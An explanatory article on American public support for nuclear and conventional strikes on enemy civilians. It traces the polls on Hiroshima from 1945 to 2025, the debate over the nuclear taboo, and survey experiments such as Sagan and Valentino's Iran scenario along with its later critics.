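# Public support for nuclear strikes that kill enemy civilians

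## American opinion on the atomic bombings, 1945 to 2025

Political scientists and psychologists study whether ordinary people would support a nuclear strike that killed large numbers of enemy civilians, and what would make them more or less willing. The only nuclear weapons ever used in war were the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima, on August 6, 1945, and Nagasaki, three days later. Japan surrendered within days. Estimates of the dead range from roughly 100,000 to more than 200,000, according to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025).

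Pollsters began asking Americans about the bombings in August 1945 and have kept asking for eighty years. Approval has fallen a long way. Researchers disagree about whether Americans have come to see nuclear weapons as morally off limits or have just stopped fighting wars in which they would be tempted to use them. The answer affects how much anyone should rely on public opinion to restrain a president who is considering a nuclear strike.

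### Terms and law

Noncombatant immunity is the moral and legal rule against deliberately attacking civilians. It is part of just war theory, a long Western tradition of thought about the ethics of fighting. openDemocracy's *Use of force* explains that this tradition underlies most of the present law of war. That law forbids armed forces to target civilians or to launch attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Its proportionality rule also forbids striking a military target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. Just war theorists add a duty of due care, which openGlobalRights describes as trying to limit civilian deaths even at some extra risk to one's own soldiers.

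It matters a great deal whether an attacker kills civilians on purpose. If an air force destroys a city to frighten the government into surrender, the killing is deliberate because the plan works by means of the deaths. If it bombs a naval base and the blast also kills families nearby, their deaths are incidental, even if the planners foresaw them. Incidental deaths may still be unlawful, for instance if they were out of proportion to the gain, if the attack made no distinction between the base and the homes around it, or if the planners neglected feasible precautions. Members of the public seem to draw a similar distinction. In research by Roblin, summarised by the security policy magazine Inkstick, support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional.

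First use means using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has not used them, while nuclear retaliation means responding to an enemy's nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima was first use, and a nuclear response to a poison gas attack would be too. Either kind of strike may or may not target civilians. A country could retaliate by deliberately burning a city, or could use nuclear weapons first against a fleet in mid-ocean.

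The law on nuclear weapons is less settled. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not say definitively whether that held when a state's survival was at stake. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, notes that a strike on warships at sea or on troops in an isolated place might not violate the laws of war. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons outright, but it binds only its members, which include no nuclear powers.

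### The polls of 1944 and 1945

When Gallup asked Americans in August 1945 whether they approved of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities, 85 percent approved, 10 percent disapproved and 5 percent had no opinion. The interview dates are uncertain. The trend table in Gallup (2005) lists August 10 to 15, the last days of the war, while a later Gallup article lists August 24 to 29. If the later dates are right, respondents already knew that Japan had agreed to surrender, and the bomb appeared to be the reason.

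In September 1945, the Roper polling firm ran a survey for *Fortune* magazine that gave Americans more than a yes-or-no choice about the bombings. *Moral Character or Character of War* (Valentino 2016) reports that 54 percent said the country should have used the two bombs on cities, as it did. Another 14 percent would have dropped one on an unpopulated region first, to show Japan its power, and bombed a city only if Japan still refused to surrender. Only 5 percent wanted no atomic bomb used at all, while 23 percent thought the United States should have quickly used many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender.

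That last answer is hard to read as a judgement about saving lives, since those who chose it regretted that the surrender had come so soon. It fits the mood of the time, when 13 percent of Americans chose "kill all Japanese" in a 1944 poll, cited by Valentino, on what to do with Japan as a country. Tannenwald points out that President Truman first publicly justified the bomb as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. Two months later, in a message to Congress, he added the argument that it had saved American lives. Racism and anger at Japan can't fully explain the support for the bombings, though, since Valentino adds that there was also almost no public opposition to the British and American bombing of German civilians, which killed nearly as many people.

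Even in 1945, small changes in wording changed poll results. Also in September 1945, the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago asked people what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. Pew Research Center's *70 years after Hiroshima, opinions have shifted on use of atomic bomb* (2015) reports that 44 percent would have bombed one city at a time, 23 percent would have wiped out cities in general, 26 percent would have bombed a place without people, and 4 percent would not have used the bomb. The share who preferred an empty target was nearly double that in Roper's poll. Very few people in either poll rejected the bomb altogether.

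By October 1945 nearly 70 percent of Americans believed that atomic weapons should never be used again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon*. Many of them must also have approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The decline

Gallup measured approval at 53 percent in 1990 and 1991, 55 percent in 1994, 59 percent in 1995 and 57 percent in 2005. The big fall came between 1945 and 1990, but Gallup's series has no readings between those years to date it more precisely. Approval changed little from 1990 to 2005.

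After that, the results vary with who asked and how. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 46 percent called the bombing "the right thing to do" in a 2015 poll commissioned by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan. When Pew asked the same year whether the bombing was justified, 56 percent said it was and 34 percent said it was not. The ten-point gap between two respectable surveys is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

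In June 2025, 35 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that the atomic bombings were justified, 31 percent said they were not, and a third were not sure. These results are not directly comparable with Pew's 2015 poll, which was conducted by telephone and had no explicit "not sure" option. The 2025 poll used a standing panel whose members answered online or by phone. Among people who gave a view, the share saying "justified" fell from 62 percent in 2015 to 53 percent in 2025, less than half the drop in the raw figures. This correction is rough, since people who take a "not sure" option may not split like everyone else when they have to choose. The difference between men and women has persisted, with men 31 points more favourable to the bombings in both Gallup's 2005 poll and Pew's 2025 poll.

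Later surveys that repeated Roper's 1945 question give a more detailed picture. Valentino ran one, which he dates to 2012 in his essay but to April and May 2013 in an endnote. Christopher Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) gives the exact 1945 percentages and those from a 2015 repetition. Sagan and Sinclair repeated the question in June 2024 with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans and reported the results in *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2024).

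| What the United States should have done (percent) | 1945 | 2012–13 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 19.4 |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated area first | 13.8 | 29.9 | 31.6 | 20.9 |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5 | 19.8 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| Quickly used many more | 22.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | not reported |

Support for dropping more bombs almost disappeared. Outright rejection grew much less steadily. It was lower in 2015 than in Valentino's survey, then more than doubled by 2024. In both of the middle surveys, about 63 percent still chose an answer that involved dropping an atomic bomb somewhere. By then, many Americans had come to favor dropping one as a warning first, then bombing a city if the warning failed.

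### A taboo, a tradition, or different wars

The best-known explanation for the change is Tannenwald's argument that a nuclear taboo has developed since 1945. She describes it as a de facto prohibition on first use that people see as a matter of right and wrong and increasingly take for granted. The taboo refers to this belief rather than to the record of non-use, since countries might refrain from using a weapon out of fear or for lack of a good target. Any nuclear use violates the taboo, however small the bomb.

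The main evidence for a nuclear taboo is that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although its leaders did not have to expect nuclear retaliation from the enemies they were fighting. Tannenwald observes in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a small nuclear weapon used against Iraqi troops in the desert would have been militarily useful and killed few civilians. Such a strike would have broken the taboo but largely respected noncombatant immunity, which shows that the two norms are separate. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 also shows this, because it killed 80,000 to 100,000 people with ordinary incendiaries, violating noncombatant immunity but not the nuclear taboo.

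Tannenwald identifies four ways the taboo against using nuclear weapons arose. Antinuclear movements and international organisations put pressure on governments. States used the issue against each other, as the Soviet Union did when it campaigned for a ban while building its own bombs. Individual leaders refrained from using the weapons, out of conscience or because they doubted their usefulness. And each year without nuclear use made it harder to justify breaking the habit.

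The influence of public opinion on nuclear restraint is easiest to see in the Korean War. Tannenwald's 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo* quotes a State Department official who warned in November 1950 that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip at a press conference that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military reasons for restraint. They had few bombs and few good targets, and they feared that an indecisive strike would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. But they listed world opinion among their concerns too. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over command in Korea, later called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality", except in retaliation or to ensure the survival of the homeland.

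However, much of the opinion that worried Washington in 1950 was foreign. The State Department was tracking European newspapers and Asian governments. The average American need not have come to reject the bomb, since a taboo among officials and diplomats could survive even if the public was fairly permissive.

T. V. Paul, another political scientist, accepts the historical cases but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition*, Paul (2010) argues that a real taboo forbids even discussing a breach, whereas nuclear states keep plans for using their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. Paul prefers a "tradition of non-use", in which leaders deter themselves because they understand how horrifying a nuclear attack would be and expect it to damage their country's reputation. Such a tradition can give way under enough pressure. Tannenwald also says that the prohibition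 is "not (yet)" fully robust, but the two terms imply different expectations about the public. If people hold a taboo, many should refuse a nuclear strike whatever it would gain, whereas support should vary with the stakes if they merely share in a tradition. One poll in Paul's notes, about a scenario involving nuclear first use, favours the second expectation. In December 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, six in ten Americans told the *Washington Post* and ABC News that a nuclear response would be acceptable if Saddam Hussein ordered chemical or biological attacks on American troops.

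The United States has not set out to kill civilians on a large scale since Vietnam, and polls seem to show that the public has turned against the practice. Valentino grants that moral views have shifted somewhat, but attributes much of the change to two other causes. American officers came to doubt that killing civilians works, and many now think it usually backfires by making the enemy fight harder or sending it recruits. Far fewer Americans have also died in recent wars, so ending one with a "death blow" against enemy cities is less attractive. Valentino argues that if the country fought another war like the one against Japan, a majority would, under certain conditions, again support bombing civilians.

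Moral objections have given way like this before. People in Britain and America condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s, according to a history that Bunk excerpts. But both sides in the Second World War then came to treat civilians in cities as legitimate targets.

The polls about 1945 fit either reading, because the moral climate and the wars changed over the same decades. Gallup's 2005 survey does suggest that something besides military need influenced opinion. Eighty percent of respondents said that the bombs had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57 percent approved of using them. At least 23 percent therefore believed that the bombs had saved American lives and still did not approve of their use. Some of them may have thought that another way of ending the war would have saved those lives too, so this is only weak evidence of moral restraint.

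### Pressing the question: the 2024 Stanford survey

To test how firmly people hold their objections to the 1945 bombings, Sagan and Sinclair repeated Roper's question in 2024. They then told the respondents who had chosen no bombs that Japan was refusing to surrender, and asked what the United States should do. Of these respondents, 45.8 percent chose to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government, 19.2 percent switched to a demonstration strike, and 10.5 percent chose to go on bombing Japanese cities with conventional weapons.

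People who had first wanted a harmless demonstration were then told that it had failed. Of these, 64 percent chose to bomb one city, and a second only if Japan did not surrender. Almost 10 percent wanted to drop two bombs, and 8 percent wanted more conventional bombing. In total, 82 percent of this group ended up supporting attacks on cities.

In total, Sagan and Sinclair count 41.3 percent of respondents as ultimately willing to use a nuclear weapon on at least one city, and 51.25 percent as willing to attack cities by one means or the other. More than a quarter were undecided. Respondents who chose peace did not always do so out of concern for Japanese civilians. About 16 percent gave isolationist reasons, such as that Japan's government was none of America's business. Sagan and Sinclair conclude that the public has no strong nuclear taboo and might be "more of a goad than a constraint"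 on a president.

The survey is good evidence that the 36.7 percent who first said "no bombs" did not all mean "no bombs whatever happens". Multiplying the percentages shows that only about 17 percent of the whole sample took that position and then chose an immediate peace when told of Japan's refusal. But the follow-up questions that Sagan and Sinclair describe challenged only people who had held back. Those who had endorsed the two bombs were not reminded, for instance, how many children died, or that Japan surrendered only after the Soviet Union had entered the war and the emperor had learned that he would not face trial. Such reminders might have changed some of their minds too. The survey also does not match Tannenwald's theory, which holds that no taboo existed in 1945, so a person could think the bombing right by the standards of that war and still regard nuclear use today as unthinkable.

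### From polls to survey experiments

That mismatch affects every poll about Hiroshima. Respondents know how the war ended, which probably raises approval of the bombing. They also know Japan as a close ally, and The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) relays the argument that this friendship and the fading of wartime hatred lower approval. Nobody can say how far the two biases cancel out. Most important, such polls do not make people face the choice the government believed it had, as CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2016), an announcement of a talk at Stanford's security research centre, points out. The government believed it had to either use the bomb or invade Japan and lose a great many soldiers, whereas a respondent in 2015 could disapprove of Hiroshima without consequences for anyone.

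In a survey experiment, respondents read a vignette, a short fictional story about a war going on now, often written as a news article. A computer assigns them at random to groups that read the same story with one detail changed, such as the number of civilians a strike would kill. Everyone then answers the same question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in party, age, temperament and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the changed detail.

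The gap in support that chance alone would produce depends on the size of the groups. For two groups of *n* people each, with support near one half, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/*n*). With 500 people in each group, that is about 3.2 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than about six points less than one time in twenty.

The wording of the final question matters as much as the story. Researchers can ask which option respondents would choose themselves (preference) or whether they would back a leader who had chosen the strike (approval). Approval is often higher, because people may support a president's decision that they would not have made. Many experiments also use a forced choice, which gives respondents no way to reject all the listed options. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used this kind of design to move the dilemma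 of 1945 into an imagined war with Iran.

Random assignment reliably measures the effect of the detail that varies between groups, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of overall support. That level depends on everything the groups' stories have in common, including who started the war, what the alternatives are, and whether the strike is described as certain to work.

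## The American experiments of 2013 and 2017

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino worked on the two American studies that did the most to establish the survey experiment as a way of testing the nuclear taboo. In both, respondents read a mock news article and chose between two military plans. The target in the 2013 study was a terrorist laboratory, and civilians would die only because they lived near it. In the 2017 study, the target was a city and the attack was meant to kill its people.

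### A laboratory in Syria

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Sagan, Valentino and the political scientist Daryl Press, tested whether Americans object to nuclear weapons as such, apart from the damage they do. Respondents read a story in which al-Qaeda is building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, and the president can attack the site with either conventional or nuclear cruise missiles. They were told that either attack would kill about 1,000 Syrian civilians, so those who rejected the nuclear missiles could not be doing so because they would kill more people in the attack.

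The nuclear missiles had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory in every version, while the conventional missiles had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the group. About 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the two weapons were equally effective, and just over half did when the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to work. More respondents approved of the nuclear strike than preferred it.

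Simple algebra helps to show how strong people's objections were. Let *L* be the harm a respondent expects if the laboratory survives, and *C* the harm, moral or practical, that they see in using a nuclear weapon. If the nuclear strike has a 90 percent chance of success and conventional missiles have a 45 percent chance, a respondent who weighs consequences will choose the nuclear strike when *C* is below 0.45*L*. If the missiles have a 70 percent chance, *C* must be below 0.2*L*. If the chances are equal, any reluctance to use a nuclear weapon would lead them to choose conventional missiles.

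On this reading, about four in five respondents felt some reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and about a third of the public gave up that reluctance once the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to succeed as the conventional ones. Nearly half still refused them. Some of these people may hold a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, meaning that they would refuse at any odds. The experiment can't show how many, because no respondent read a version in which the conventional missiles were almost sure to fail.

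The reasons people gave for opposing the nuclear strike are better evidence on that point. Opponents' main fear was setting a precedent: if the United States used a nuclear weapon, other countries might one day use one against it or its allies. This is a worry about consequences, mostly for Americans. Someone with this worry could in principle change their mind on learning that other countries were unlikely to follow the example. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use and decides mainly on military usefulness. That looks more like Paul's tradition of non-use than a taboo, although people may also give a strategic reason when what they feel is moral unease.

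The Syrian scenario made it fairly easy to support a strike because the target was military and the enemy was close to having a nuclear bomb. Respondents could choose the nuclear missiles and still believe in noncombatant immunity if they considered 1,000 incidental deaths proportionate to stopping nuclear terrorism.

### Hiroshima moved to Iran

Sagan and Valentino removed all of those mitigating circumstances in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in July 2015, the month Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme. It surveyed a representative sample of 780 American adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*.

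The story begins with Iran breaking the nuclear agreement and the United States imposing severe sanctions. Iran's air force then attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people. The National Interest points out that the same number died at Pearl Harbor, a parallel the story does not mention. Congress declares war. American air strikes destroy Iran's air force, its air defences and all its nuclear facilities, but its government refuses to surrender unconditionally, so the president orders an invasion to overthrow it. After a few months the fighting has stalled and 10,000 American soldiers are dead.

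At this point the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, give the president two options. The army can fight on to Tehran, with an expected 20,000 more American deaths, or the United States can carry out a "shock strike" on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. According to the article, the strike would involve "deliberately killing civilians" to shock the government into surrender. Respondents therefore could not assume that the civilian deaths would be an unintended result of attacking a military or industrial target.

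Each respondent read one of three versions. The strike on Mashhad was either a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million, or a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. The ground war was the same in every version.

A nuclear strike in this scenario would be first use against a country that has no nuclear weapons, and it would directly violate the rule against attacking civilians. If many Americans had absorbed the norm against either, one would expect many to oppose the strike.

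### Preference and approval

Sagan and Valentino asked respondents which of the two options they preferred. They also asked, according to Washington Monthly, how much respondents would approve or disapprove if the United States went ahead with the strike.

| Strike on Mashhad | Civilians killed per US soldier spared | Preferred the strike (percent) | Would approve of the strike (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
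| Nuclear, 100,000 deaths | 5 | 55.6 | just over 59 |
| Nuclear, 2 million deaths | 100 | 47.7 | just over 59 |
| Conventional, 100,000 deaths | 5 | 67 | 60 or slightly more |

The finding that drew the most attention was that nearly 60 percent of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to spare 20,000 American soldiers. Sagan called this the study's most shocking result in an interview with Stanford News. But 52.3 percent of the same group would rather have continued the ground war, so some respondents approved of the strike without preferring it. Readers who hear only that "most Americans would kill 2 million Iranians" will probably assume, wrongly, that most preferred the strike.

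The difference between the two answers means that at least 11 percent of the group preferred the ground war but would still have approved of the nuclear strike. Some may have found both options tolerable, and others may have thought the public should stand behind a president in wartime. The survey did not separate these motives.

With conventional bombs, approval seems to have been lower than preference. Two-thirds of respondents preferred the conventional strike to the ground war, but Washington Monthly puts approval at about 60 percent. That would mean some people disapproved of the bombing but picked it because they had to choose and thought the ground war was worse. So approval isn't just a more lenient version of preference.

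Preference is probably a better guide than approval to what people think is right, but approval is more useful for predicting how far public opinion would restrain a president. A president who had already decided on a strike would mostly want to know whether the country would accept it. Whether 100,000 or 2 million civilians would die made no difference to approval.

These answers are hard to reconcile with what Americans say about nuclear weapons in general. In a 2010 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which Sagan and Valentino discuss in their review of earlier polls, 57 percent agreed that the United States should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and another 20 percent said it should never use them, so 77 percent opposed first use. If the same proportions held in 2015, at least 36 percent of Americans would have both rejected first use in principle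 and approved of it against Mashhad. This is only a rough minimum, since the two surveys used different samples five years apart, but it suggests that many people hold the principle without having thought about a case in which following it would require a serious sacrifice.

Tannenwald found the results "disturbing". She told Washington Monthly that no majority has supported first use in the abstract in polls since the mid-1950s, but that people "seem quite willing" when pushed in a crisis. This is a considerable concession from the scholar most associated with the taboo. It is still compatible with her theory, which is largely about what governments and officials feel able to do and never required ordinary people to oppose nuclear use under every kind of pressure.

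### Five civilians per soldier, or a hundred

The two nuclear versions differ only in the number of Iranians killed. In the first, the strike kills 100,000 civilians and spares 20,000 American soldiers, or five civilian deaths for each American life spared. In the second, it kills 2 million civilians, which raises the ratio to a hundred to one. The share of respondents who preferred the strike was 7.9 percentage points lower when it killed twenty times as many civilians.

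The 780 people were split into three groups of about 260. By the standard error formula in the previous section, a gap between two groups of that size has to exceed about 8.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. So the true fall in preference might have been anywhere from zero to 16 points. Approval did not fall. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan told an audience at Harvard the difference was statistically insignificant but politically "very significant", because people "didn't drop off, even at killing two million".

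If respondents were weighing lives against each other, each would have a maximum number of Iranian civilians they would be willing to kill to save one American soldier. About 44 percent of respondents would have a maximum below five, since they would reject both nuclear strikes, and about 48 percent would have one above a hundred, since they would accept both. Only about 8 percent would fall between five and a hundred, although that range covers most of the ratios that someone trying to balance the two sides might plausibly choose.

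Nearly half of the public answered as if an Iranian civilian's life were worth less than a hundredth of an American soldier's. Sagan had expected Americans to put their own troops first, but he told Washington Monthly that he found the extent of the preference "very disturbing".

Probably few respondents weighed the deaths this way. Some may have decided on grounds that depend little on the number of victims, such as whether Iran deserved the attack or whether deliberately killing civilians is ever acceptable. Others may have read both figures as simply "a great many people". The ratio may also overstate the imbalance that some respondents thought they were accepting. A march on Tehran would kill Iranians too, including civilians, and a respondent who expected it to kill a great many could see the strike as a much less lopsided exchange. Later experiments, including those in *When Our Minds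 Go Nuclear* (2026), varied the other side of the ratio, the number of American soldiers expected to die.

None of these explanations shows that Americans hold a strong norm of noncombatant immunity, since a person who firmly held it would reject the strike at five civilians per soldier, or even at one. But they do make it risky to quote "a hundred to one" as a measure of how Americans value foreign lives, because the survey shows only that multiplying the victims by twenty did little to change people's minds.

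### The same city with ordinary bombs

Someone might oppose a nuclear strike on Mashhad because the weapon is nuclear or because the victims are civilians. The conventional version replaces the nuclear weapon with conventional bombs and keeps the death toll the same, so only the objection to killing civilians remains.

Preference for the strike then rose from 55.6 to 67 percent. This rise of about 11 points measures how much the word "nuclear" reduced public support for the strike. It is probably not due to chance, though with groups of this size the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 points. Moral objections may not explain all of it. The opponents in *Atomic Aversion* mostly worried about precedent, and in the Iran story people may also have thought of fallout or damage to the country's reputation. Whatever part of the rise reflects a belief that nuclear weapons are wrong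 in themselves, it represents a small share of American opinion.

Most respondents who opposed the strikes called them unethical, but their judgements of the nuclear and conventional attacks that killed 100,000 people did not differ significantly. Sagan and Valentino concluded that "anti-nuclear norms add little to the aversion to killing civilians" (quoted in The Journalist's Resource). About 44 percent of respondents rejected the nuclear strike and 33 percent rejected the conventional one, so about three-quarters of the opposition to bombing Mashhad would have existed without a nuclear weapon.

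The principle of noncombatant immunity seems to account for most of the restraint that people credit to the nuclear taboo, but only a third of the public held to it. The other two-thirds were prepared to have American aircraft deliberately kill 100,000 civilians in their homes to frighten their government. The law of war forbids this whatever the weapon. Sagan and Valentino describe public support for the rule as "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

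That judgement goes a little beyond the experiment's evidence. Nobody measured how many respondents believed in noncombatant immunity before they read about the war, so the results don't show how many abandoned the rule under pressure and how many had never held it. The difference could matter to anyone who hopes to strengthen the norm, because a reminder might work on people who half believe in it but would probably do little for those who don't.

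### Ending the war without the strike

In August 1945, the American government let Japan understand that it would not remove the emperor or put him on trial. Sagan and Valentino note that Hirohito later said he would have gone on fighting without such assurances, even after the two bombs. To find out whether Americans would accept a similar bargain today, they offered some respondents a third option. In exchange for an end to the war, the United States would let Iran's supreme leader at the time of the survey, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, stay on as a spiritual leader with no political power, and would not prosecute him for war crimes.

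Preble reports that 41.1 percent chose the deal and 40.3 percent chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. The remaining 18.6 percent presumably chose to continue the ground war to Tehran. In the version without a deal, 55.6 percent preferred the same strike and 44.4 percent preferred the ground war. Offering the deal therefore reduced support for the ground war by more than half and support for the strike by just over a quarter, so most of the deal's support came from people who would otherwise have chosen the ground war.

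This result is the hardest in the study to explain as a wish to save American soldiers. The deal required no further deaths on either side, so the strike could not save more lives, however little weight a respondent gave to Iranian ones. The 40 percent who still chose the strike must have wanted something else, and Sagan and Valentino also point to "something other than pure utilitarian assessments". Preble calls it a hunger for vengeance.

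A desire for revenge probably explains some of the opposition to a deal, but respondents could have had other reasons, so the figure isn't a clean measure of that desire. Iran had just broken an agreement in the story, and some respondents might not have trusted it to keep another. Others may have thought that letting a leader escape punishment for an attack that killed 2,403 Americans would encourage another attack. Neither reason clearly justifies burning a city, since the ground war was still an option.

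Support for the strike also depended on which options people were given. Adding the deal as an option lowered it from 56 percent to 40 percent. Critics later objected to the forced choice in general on these grounds, and UMass Amherst reports that most people rejected both the strike and the ground war when Carpenter and Montgomery let them answer in their own words.

### Who supported the strikes

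Americans' views on the death penalty best predicted whether they supported the strikes. Among those who approved of the death penalty, 67.3 percent supported the strikes, compared with 31.5 percent of those who opposed it. The gap between the parties was smaller, with 69.5 percent of Republicans and 48.4 percent of Democrats in favour. Age made nearly as much difference as party, with support at 70.5 percent among people aged 60 and over and 51.6 percent among younger people. Race and education made no significant difference, according to The Journalist's Resource.

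These gaps are correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the versions of the story, but not people's party or opinion about executions, so the gaps don't prove that changing a person's view of the death penalty would change their view of bombing Mashhad. Older respondents might have been more willing because of their age or because they grew up closer to the Second World War, and researchers can't separate these explanations with one survey. Still, the 36-point gap linked to views on punishing murderers suggests that many people thought of the strike as a punishment. Support also extended across groups, including nearly half of Democrats and most people under 60.

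Women were as willing as men to use nuclear weapons, and in some versions more willing. This is surprising because men have been much more favourable to the bombings of 1945. In Stanford News, Sagan explains that women usually oppose wars because they are more protective of the people close to them, and that the same instinct leads them to support the bomb when the choice is between American soldiers and foreign civilians. The study did not test this idea. It may also be that ordinary polls hide many women's opinions behind a "not sure" answer, which the study's forced choice removed.

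### Blaming the people of Mashhad

When Sagan and Valentino asked supporters of the strikes to explain their views in their own words, most talked about saving American lives or ending the war quickly, which is close to what Truman said. A smaller number wrote about the Iranians. One said that they had been "dancing in the streets" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and another wrote "Kill the cockroaches". Preble presents such answers as representative of a deep hatred of Iran, but most supporters gave other reasons, so these answers are better evidence that such hatred exists than of how common it is.

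In answer to closed questions, 84 percent of those who favoured the strike thought that Iran's leaders were morally responsible for the civilian deaths because Iran had started the war. Almost 70 percent also agreed that the civilians themselves shared some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. Sagan told Washington Monthly that he was surprised by "how easily and somewhat creatively" people blamed Iranians for an American attack on them.

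People have long blamed leaders in arguments about war, and one can believe that an aggressor is guilty of everything that follows without thinking that its subjects are fair targets. Blaming the civilians goes much further. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take part in the fighting, and failing to overthrow their government does not count as taking part. If living under a bad government made people liable to attack, almost no one in an enemy dictatorship would be a noncombatant. A city the size of Mashhad also contains children, and opponents of the regime who have no means of removing it.

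It isn't clear whether respondents blamed Iranians before or after choosing the strike. Some may have supported it because they thought Iranians deserved it, while others may have chosen it to save soldiers and then blamed Iranians to feel better about the deaths. Stanford News describes the blame as retrospective, which fits the second account, but a single survey can't show which came first. The 70 percent figure may also be somewhat inflated, since people tend to agree with statements an interviewer presents, particularly when agreeing makes their previous answer look better.

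Truman also mixed regret with blame. In a letter of August 11, 1945, he wrote that nobody was more disturbed than he was by the use of atomic bombs, but that he was also greatly disturbed by Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners. Most of the people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had nothing to do with the attack or the murders.

### Other enemies and real wars

Sagan and Valentino argue that their experiment is a conservative test because a news article can't reproduce the fear and anger of a real war. They expect that actual support for a strike would be higher. That is plausible for anger, and the polls of 1945 support this. But in a real crisis, allies would object, and so would some politicians and generals. In the experiment, the Joint Chiefs laid out the options without recommending one, and respondents heard no argument against the strike. Whether a real war would raise or lower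 support would depend a lot on who spoke first and how forcefully.

The choice of enemy probably raised support. Preble cites a 2013 Gallup survey in which about nine in ten Americans viewed Iran unfavourably, making it the least-liked country on a list that included North Korea. In the story, Iran also struck first, which gave respondents a further reason for hostility. Preble doubts that the public would be as willing to support a nuclear attack in a war the United States had started, and neither experiment tested that.

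When the 2017 study appeared, many readers had North Korea in mind, because President Trump had just threatened it with "fire and fury". North Korea was about as unpopular as Iran. But Sagan told Washington Monthly that he would not apply the findings directly to North Korea, because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons against South Korea, Japan and the nearly 30,000 American troops in the region, even if it could not reach the American mainland. In the Iran scenario, American air strikes had already destroyed all of Iran's nuclear infrastructure, so respondents who chose the strike had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

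## Whether the survey answers show real attitudes: the dispute since 2019

Two-thirds of the Americans who read about a conventional attack on Mashhad preferred it to the ground war. They could choose only between those two options, and the story did not mention that the attack would be a war crime. The political scientists Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Alexander Montgomery of Reed College suspected that these features explained much of the support. They repeated the conventional version of the Iran scenario with 2,500 Americans, again through YouGov, and varied the questions around it. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they concluded that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

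Sagan and Valentino had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same story. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as what people say when they have more options, and partly about what counts as a person's real attitude when small changes to a survey can move support by ten or twenty points.

### Questions about ethics and law

One group in the replication answered Sagan and Valentino's original question, which did not mention ethics or law. Respondents used a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to lean toward either continuing the ground war or launching the strike. Carpenter and Montgomery report in OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* that 57 percent leaned toward the strike, ten points fewer than in 2015. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since the 2015 figure came from only about 260 people and has a margin of error of nearly six points. A majority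 still chose to bomb the city, so the replication confirmed the original result for this question.

Before choosing, another group said how strongly they agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians intentionally and directly in war. About 80 percent agreed, 10 percent disagreed and 10 percent were not sure. In this group, 46 percent then preferred the strike. The question gave people no new information, but asking it lowered support by 11 points, about as much as Sagan and Valentino's switch from conventional to nuclear bombs.

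Carpenter and Montgomery also asked some respondents whether the law allows attacks on civilians, and told some of them that it never does. About 80 percent knew that such attacks are illegal.

| Respondents | Preferred the strike (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answered only the original question | 57 |
| Answered a question about ethics first | 46 |
| Wrote what they would do as president | 34 |
| Knew that attacking civilians is illegal | 45 |
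| Got the question about the law wrong | 72 |

The 27-point gap linked to knowing the law is only a correlation, unlike the effects of the ethics question and of open answers. People already inclined to bomb the city may have assumed that doing so was legal.

The drop after the ethics question could have more than one cause. The question may have turned some respondents against the strike by reminding them of something they believed. Others may have wanted to avoid contradicting the answer they had just given. Outside surveys, politicians and journalists who talk about war crimes put people under much the same pressure to be consistent.

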